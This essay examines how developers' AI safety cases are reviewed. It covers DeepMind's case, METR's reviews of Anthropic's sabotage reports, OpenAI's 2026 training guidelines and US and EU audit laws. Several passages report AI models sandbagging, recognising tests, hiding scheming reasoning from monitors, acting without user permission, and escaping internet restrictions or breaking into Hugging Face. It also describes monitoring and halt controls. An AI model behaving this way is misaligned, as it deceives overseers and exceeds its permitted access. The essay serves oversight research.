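Some of these findings would fit gaming, since a developer that wanted to reassure people with little effort might well make a sweeping claim and describe a short assertion as threat modelling. But DeepMind also made its tests public. The reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters and notes that DeepMind had already raised ten of them itself. A team trying to get a weak argument past its readers would be unlikely to publish so many reasons to doubt it.

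Confirmation bias better explains how DeepMind treated those doubts. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging, that the comparisons with humans were unreliable and that some pass marks were "somewhat arbitrary". It still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating how much risk the doubts left. Citing only the half of a paper that supports a conclusion is also typical of someone who already believes it, although a single such citation could also be deliberate.

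The missing definition, system description and hazard analysis probably reflect an immature field, as the reviewers themselves believe. They say the shortcomings are not unique to DeepMind. Feakins and colleagues found that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, like DeepMind's, had attached evidence directly to a claim without explaining why it supported the claim, in their case in an argument about cyber-attacks. The institute has no model of its own to get approved, so this fault can arise without any incentive to game a review.

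Feakins and colleagues write that engineers in established industries would list the hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest. Someone with formal responsibility would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Industry standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, help engineers decide how much rigour each hazard requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so each developer decides for itself what counts as a hazard and when it has done enough.

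Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at later stages. A regime that approves each training run would need something like this, along with a way to connect it to later decisions about release. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models. The reviewers of DeepMind's case make the related point, in their counter-case about the company, that test results for one version of a model may not apply after an update, and that a company under commercial pressure may relax the oversight its safety case assumes.

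### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's reports concern sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. They published it as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

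METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on much closer access than the DeepMind review. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from its tests, and answered questions in writing and on calls. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about scheming or deception. Such penalties could teach a model to hide these thoughts from the people and software that monitor its reasoning.

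The checklist exposed an error. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the published report would have had little chance of finding this mistake. But the correction also depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate and to report an answer that weakened its own case.

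METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it completed only one interview before finishing the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into newer models. Such checks are more likely to catch a careless developer than a dishonest one, which could withhold a document that the reviewer did not know existed.

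Anthropic removed some technical details from the public report, such as how it trains its models and filters their data. METR compared the two versions, judged the cuts reasonable, and said the public report marked all of them accurately. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some of the evidence it had withheld, though readers still could not see the evidence itself.

Over successive drafts, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and minor ones from 17 to nine, as Anthropic addressed many of its objections. The main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad goals and recognise tests by something like instinct, without writing down any of its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

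Revising a safety case normally improves it, but the developer also learns which sentences the reviewer objects to. A later reader may be unable to tell whether the developer fixed a weakness or only reworded it. METR (2026) addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 report that it received on 11 February and 3 March. Each review has an appendix on the differences between the versions, and METR recommends reading the review of the earlier one, which records its initial objections.

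That review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), is more critical than the one from 2025. It broadly accepts Anthropic's five redactions but raises two major objections to the argument. One is that the model might have recognised Anthropic's behavioural tests, which had also missed some minor misconduct. The other is that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities. Employees know the model well, but they work for the applicant and may share its optimism.

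METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. One reason was that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before training or release would not have this evidence.

Some of the information that reassured METR did not appear in Anthropic's report. The company answered more than two dozen questions, and METR dropped or downgraded some objections as a result. One concerned whether training tasks had rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic said that its automated scan for this had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those tasks. It also disclosed flaws in an experiment that tested the model's ability to secretly complete suspicious side tasks. The flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was. Learning of them made METR slightly less worried about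 that ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments.

METR also reviewed another Anthropic report's section on the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again doubted evidence from a staff survey, citing its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

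The reviewers of the two companies also answered different questions. METR assessed both whether Anthropic's conclusions were right and how well Anthropic had argued for them, and it drew on its own tests of Anthropic's models. Barrett and colleagues asked only whether DeepMind had justified its claim. For Opus 4.6, METR decided, roughly, that Anthropic's conclusion was right but its argument was weak. Under an approval regime, a reviewer who approves a case because other evidence supports its conclusion does part of the applicant's job and gives the applicant less reason to write a better argument next time.

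Anthropic had the right to check the 2025 review for confidential information before publication, but made no changes. The companies covered by METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### What a review costs

Money is a minor obstacle to outside review. At an assumed $25,000 per person-month, the review of DeepMind's case would have cost $100,000, or 0.02% of the $500m that approval of a training run was worth in the earlier illustration. A review with ten times the staff would cost only $1m.

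Finding time for an outside review is harder. DeepMind limited its safety case to the model's immediate successors within four months, so a three-month review would have taken most of that period even if it had started at once. The review appeared about 11 months after the case. The first review of Anthropic took about ten weeks, from the official start on 20 August 2025 to publication on 28 October. The review of Anthropic's section on automated research came out in May 2026 and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

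A more complete submission would save reviewers time. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their effort reconstructing what DeepMind had not supplied, such as a description of the system, although they had noticed many of the problems on first reading. They say that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them quickly reject the case and ask for the missing parts. A regulator could do the same, which would give developers a reason to submit complete cases. But a complete case would still need careful judgement, and the four person-months covered only one round of criticism and no new tests of the model.

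AI may make safety cases much easier to write without making them easier to judge. In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and other colleagues warn that AI can produce documents that look coherent even if no human understands the system. A developer could then comply on paper with almost no effort. They propose that the person who decides whether to deploy a system should have to show that they understand it, for example by explaining the argument or predicting what the system will do. They have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them.

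### Whether criticism discourages publication

Barrett and colleagues worry that publishing criticism of a safety case could discourage developers from sharing others. The concern is reasonable, because DeepMind published an unusually clear argument and received dozens of pages of criticism that it would have avoided by keeping its reasoning private.

Anthropic's behaviour is mildly reassuring. After the criticism in 2025, it published more risk reports and let the same reviewer examine them. But Anthropic had an easier experience than DeepMind, because it saw the criticism in advance with time to respond, and the reviewer agreed with its main conclusion. Its safety policy may also have given it less choice about publishing.

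Public safety cases can be useful beyond the decision they support. In their follow-up, Barrett and colleagues imagine a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its code. They were able to base this example on DeepMind's safety case and the review of it. They say that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases of this kind. The review cannot be the main reason they don't, since it had been out for only about four months.

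Some of the recommendations could make criticism easier to accept. Barrett and colleagues want safety arguments to name the company as the author instead of individual employees, so that criticism does not fall on particular people. They would also let developers keep sensitive evidence from the public if the developers disclose that it exists and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

If approval were compulsory, a developer could not avoid criticism by submitting nothing, but it could disclose fewer doubts. Barrett and colleagues say that a completed safety case should have no unresolved defeaters, apart from doubts whose remaining risk the developer has assessed and justified accepting. This standard is sensible, but omitting a doubt takes less work than justifying its acceptance. The definition of a military safety case that Haddon-Cave replaced had the same drawback. If developers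 expect reviewers to hold such admissions against them, they may leave doubts like the ten DeepMind volunteered out of the next safety case, and reviewers will have to find them.

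## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs in 2026

DeepMind and Anthropic wrote their safety arguments about models they had already trained. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training software rewards the attempts that score well. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

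OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

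The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. The developer already has a working model when reinforcement learning starts, so a reviewer can check more than they could before pretraining. However, the model may already have dangerous abilities when the review begins.

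OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines are voluntary, and in September OpenAI was still writing a framework to turn them into fixed practice.

### Dissent, vetoes and performance reviews

Under the guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, and the team has to answer it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlines the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and lists dissents as "pre-mortems". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and explain how. A dissent report can serve as a short counter-case. It makes tailoring harder, because the argument has to hold up against a reader who is trying to break it, and it counters confirmation bias by making someone responsible for looking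 for danger.

OpenAI staff had already raised doubts without such a procedure. In the New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) describe emails that two employees sent to senior executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no extra security measures followed. The Times saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and the emails may not show everything the executives considered. A dissent report would at least have put the warning in front of the people approving the run.

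A team that must answer a dissenter's doubts can still answer them wrongly, as Boeing's engineers sometimes did with each other's doubts about MCAS. The people approving a run therefore have to judge whether the team's answer resolves the doubt. The dissenter also needs enough time. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and a colleague with two spare days would probably find far fewer problems.

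Several senior managers then review the safety case, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The individual vetoes make it less useful to tailor the argument to one sympathetic executive, because it still has to persuade the others.

Suppose any of three reviewers can veto a training run, and each has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw in its safety case. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. But if all three rely on a summary that leaves out an alarming test result, they will probably all miss the flaw, so vetoes offer little protection against selective evidence. Vetoes also block some safe runs: if each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, about 27% are blocked. This gives even an honest team a reason to play down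 harmless doubts.

Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that veto power is not confined to one level of management. Technical staff are more likely than executives to know about a test that the safety case omits.

The managers in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. This mainly addresses paper compliance, because a manager who treats the document as a formality may be marked down for it later. It could also deter individuals from deliberate gaming. Suppose a manager gets a $200,000 bonus if a run is approved, and gaming raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of $40,000. If being caught would cost her $500,000 in pay, gaming stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 8%. In the earlier example,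 deterring the whole company at a similar chance of detection took a fine of about $1bn.

However, OpenAI sets both the bonus and the penalty, and it gains from approval. The effect also depends on what the performance reviews measure. A manager who loses pay for every incident has a reason to record fewer of them, so the penalty should be for concealing an incident or ignoring a known risk.

### Records, audits and halts

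OpenAI recommends that developers keep transcripts of their agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter, such as write-once accounts. The main purpose is to stop agents from hiding what they did and to help investigators. It also makes it riskier for a team to leave a bad test out of its safety case, because the team cannot delete the transcript. A registration rule for AI would need a similar automatic log, although the log would not record which results the team agreed in advance to count as a pass.

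Somebody also has to read the transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had too much material to read. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. A team could therefore preserve an incriminating result and still expect nobody to notice it.

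The guidelines also provide for audits and auditor access, which is the main remedy for a summary that leaves things out. METR, for example, exposed an error in Anthropic's account of its training by asking for details behind the company's answer. How much OpenAI's provision helps depends on who chooses the auditors, whether they can look for records that nobody has mentioned, and whether they can report to anyone outside the company.

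If new facts undermine the safety case, the run has to stop. This rule counters the practice of completing a safety case and then ignoring it while the system changes. It would have required Boeing to reopen its analysis after redesigning MCAS, and the Nimrod team to reopen its hazard grades after the duct rupture.

Under OpenAI's rule, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, so staff cannot keep it going by ignoring the alert. When other new facts emerge, someone has to decide whether the safety case still holds. The people who know the run best will often notice a problem first, but they also have the most to lose from stopping.

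Some of the technical guidelines deal with models that mislead their testers. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run if exceeded. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Thresholds also work as a form of pre-registration if the developer fixes them before seeing the results.

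### Reviewers who work for the developer

The safety case's author, the senior reviewers and the executives who approve the run all work for OpenAI, much as Boeing's authorized representatives worked for Boeing. A chief scientist may even have to judge a run he helped to plan. Shortly before the guidelines came out, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and called for independent verification.

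Internal reviewers sometimes refuse approval. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the model was more deceptive about what it had done than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more willing to proceed without a user's permission. The bad test results had evidently reached people who could act on them.

OpenAI probably lost little from the refusal, however. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. The value of approval, V in the deterrence inequality, was therefore much lower than it would be for a run that OpenAI expected to decide a race with its rivals.

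David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that reform has to go beyond specific rules or new laws and change companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way. Robinson's view carries some weight because he helped write the kind of document that a reviewer would rely on. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general also blamed OpenAI's culture in a November lawsuit, which accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

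### What OpenAI had put into practice by December

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and carried out a safety review before each stage, with oversight from an internal group and a board committee. According to IT之家, the process requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases.

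OpenAI also reported that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a system called the Control Room can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built the system into the infrastructure that runs the models, so a halt does not depend on each research team making its own off switch.

OpenAI had already tightened its response to alerts in August. Help Net Security reports that teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security breach is false. Like a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by 20%.

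These are the company's own descriptions of its procedures. To judge whether the reviews constrain the company, an outsider would need to know how many runs reviewers have vetoed, what the dissent reports argued and whether any objection changed a plan.

OpenAI also set deadlines for publishing incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases can take longer. The deadlines make it harder for OpenAI to hold back bad news until after an approval, but the company still decides how it classifies each case, and the most serious incidents are likely to be complex.

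By 1 December OpenAI was proposing a similar duty for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set capability level. The plan leaves open who would enforce this and what role governments would have.

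OpenAI prefers to set these levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

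A developer could avoid having to prove anything by measuring perplexity on text that its model predicts badly, or by improving the model in ways that perplexity does not measure. OpenAI has published figures for its own models to help establish a common measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

### The Hugging Face investigation and the October dismissals

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI initially gave the three researchers, two of them from METR, only two days on site, but later invited them back twice. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three and a critic of safety cases, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

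METR was not paid for the investigation. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI give it free access to their models. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, it therefore had no fee to lose by being strict. But companies can refuse it access, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

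In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes all three as closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. Two say they were told the dismissals were over their contact with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

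Both accounts could be true, because someone working with an outside organisation might share more than the company had authorised. OpenAI has good reasons to enforce limits on what its staff share. Details of how its agents escaped could help an attacker, and a company that cannot trust its staff with secrets will be reluctant to let them work with outsiders at all. But an outside reviewer learns most from employees who explain what the official documents leave out, and if the limits are vague, an employer can treat those explanations as misconduct.

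To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what they were allowed to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. As of early December, no independent finding on any of these questions is known.

The dismissals could make gaming easier even if OpenAI was right to make them. As an invented example, suppose ten employees know that a safety case omits an alarming test, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling the reviewer. The chance that at least one tells the reviewer is 65%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 3%, the overall chance falls to 26%. Mowshowitz calls this a potential chilling effect, and nobody has measured its actual size. OpenAI could reduce it by stating precisely what staff may tell an approved reviewer, and legal protection for whistleblowers could also help.

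### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. This access would especially help against selective evidence, because an evaluator who can search the company's records might find a test that its staff had not mentioned.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four organisations study the safety or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI said the programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, according to ITPro.

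| Assessor | What it will examine | Length or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal, with a separate study of monitoring not yet finally agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
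| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms fall short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

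OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

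Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but OpenAI could also use its veto to exclude a strict reviewer. Mother Jones makes a similar criticism of the programme, and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

Money is less of a concern with Transluce than with Goodfire, because Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally delay a reviewer's move to a job at the company under review.

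OpenAI and each organisation agreed on a scope, so the evidence can still be selective in what it covers. Under this agreement, METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies but cannot choose a different run. Mowshowitz objects that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce will see safety case documentation, which may reveal some compliance that exists only on paper, but its task is to assess the alignment tests.

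The rules on publication are stronger in one respect, because readers will know that something is missing, which they often don't when a company selects its own evidence. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, but Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers still won't know whether OpenAI refused because the information was damaging or because publishing it would be dangerous.

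Transluce will report its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The committee could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model that Transluce cannot discuss in public, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

Transluce was due to start its pilot in early December and intends to follow up with broader access in early 2027. Apollo plans to publish two reports from its four months of work. It is unclear whether Anthropic's embedded evaluators had started by early December.

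## Who chooses, pays and protects reviewers under the laws and plans of 2026

OpenAI negotiated the terms of its embedded evaluators' work, and no law required it to give them access. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors in the same way, and most violations went unreported. The maximum fines in the American state laws are far too small to deter a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

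### The rules compared

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for managing catastrophic risks) and to report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit (Cooley, 2026). Illinois added this requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. On 9 September California's governor signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act, the White House Accord of 29 September and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which three leading developers plan to set up.

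| Rules and their status in December 2026 | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer may see and publish | Maximum cost of a false statement | Protection for staff who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (signed, audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | All materials reasonably necessary; the developer publishes a redacted report | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Safety staff who go to officials or certain colleagues |
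| California SB 53 (in force) | No audit required | – | – | $1m per violation | Safety staff, on similar terms |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | No audit required | – | – | $1m, then $3m | General labour law only |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed, main rules due by 2028 and 2029) | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The auditor's report goes to the developer and must list gaps in access | The auditor can lose its registration | The auditor's own employees |
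| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | The developer, but the European Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer, for evaluators it hires | The Commission can demand access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower law |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer | Not specified | No duty to publish | None | Not specified |
| SAFA (planned) | Not settled, but SAFA would certify auditors | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

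None of these rules requires a developer to get a reviewer's approval before a training run. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement lists owners and contacts rather than risks.

Of the laws and plans covered here, only the European rules let a public authority choose the reviewer. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, if the developer's documents are insufficient or the model may pose a systemic risk. This power is for investigations, not routine audits. Developers can also sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions, but the developer chooses the evaluators.

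### What an Illinois auditor can do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its strictest duties to companies with more than $500m in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. It prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result.

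These rules prevent a crude form of capture but not the subtler one that Duflo and colleagues studied. An auditor who charges $2m a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years has $18m of future fees at stake after the first audit. The developer can put pressure on the auditor without linking any payment to the result, because it can hire someone else next year. The Illinois law also lacks two safeguards that even Gujarat's old rules had: a limit on how long a firm could audit the same plant, and a certificate that auditors had to hold and the regulator could withdraw.

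The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, so it could find a test result that a public report left out. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the premises, and may forbid it to copy them or take notes. These limits protect secrets that could be dangerous if leaked, though they also make it harder to compare hundreds of documents or to prove later what one of them contained.

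The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. Because a developer risks a fine if it breaks its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. For example, a company could be found to have broken a pledge to test each model for 1,000 hours, but probably not a pledge to do "appropriate testing". The audit may therefore catch a developer that follows a demanding framework only on paper, but miss one whose framework requires nothing.

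The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy, so if the developer removes a damaging passage on weak grounds, the officials who might object won't see it in their copy either.

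The prospect of lawsuits could also make developers less open with their auditors. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it may involve lawyers in its most candid discussions of risk, and an auditor might then have no right to read them.

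### California's rules for auditors

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an IVO. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over conflicts of interest, false reports or poor work.

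Under an earlier draft, if a certified model hurt someone and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (see the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). In the final law, an audit is merely relevant evidence. The change makes certification less valuable to an honest developer, but it also reduces what a developer can gain by finding a lenient certifier.

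AB 1405 sets rules of conduct for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the state. They may not audit their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the client within the previous 12 months. Each report must list material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. This helps against selective evidence, because the auditor has to disclose refusals that readers would otherwise not know about. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 itself does not require the client to publish it.

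The legislature weakened the rule on auditors who leave to work for a client. Early drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they work on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a leading AI company can therefore write a favorable report and apply the day after signing it. A 12-month ban would have reduced that temptation, but it might also have discouraged skilled researchers from auditing, because so many of the good jobs are at the developers.

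### The fines against the $1bn example

In the worked example at the start, only a fine above $1bn would deter a developer seeking approval worth $500m with a 10% chance of being caught. Illinois caps the fine at $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, so the state would have to prove 334 violations before the maximum fines reached $1bn. Even if detection were certain, a $1m fine would be far below the $100m that the developer expected to gain.

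This comparison is somewhat unfair to Illinois, because a developer there is not asking for permission to train and may gain much less from a false statement. Under the example's other assumptions, a $1m fine deters gaming when approval is worth less than $500,000. A legislature that required approval for each training run could not simply copy the existing caps.

The European ceiling on fines rises with a developer's size, and at 3% of worldwide turnover it exceeds $1bn once turnover passes about $33bn. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the ceiling applies when a developer gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, and to other breaches. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it may impose much less.

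The Illinois Act's rule on false statements is strict, though its fines are less so. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and it escapes liability only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. The state therefore doesn't have to prove deliberate deceit, which prosecutors failed to prove against Boeing's chief technical pilot. A developer could be fined even if its team sincerely but unreasonably dismissed an alarming result. But the Act contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

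### What staff may disclose, and to whom

Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to state or federal officials, to their superiors, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

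The outside auditor is not on the list of recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures. The Act gives the auditor a right to documents but does not mention interviews with staff. An employee who knew that a safety report omitted a failed test would be protected if she told the attorney general, but would have to rely on some other law if she told the auditor. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say the company cited their contact with outside safety organisations, which the list would not have covered either. Adding the auditor to the list would cost the state almost nothing.

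Enforcement is uncertain as well. The Act does not fine developers for retaliation, and it gives individuals no right to sue under it. But according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for disclosures made in good faith. That law may give a dismissed employee a better remedy.

California's SB 53 has similar protections for safety staff, and AB 1405 extends protection to employees of audit firms. A firm may not stop its staff from reporting the firm's misconduct to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punish them for doing so. Such reports could expose a firm that signs off on work it has not read, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. New York's law has no comparable section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of a substantial danger to public safety.

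### The Accord and the planned industry body

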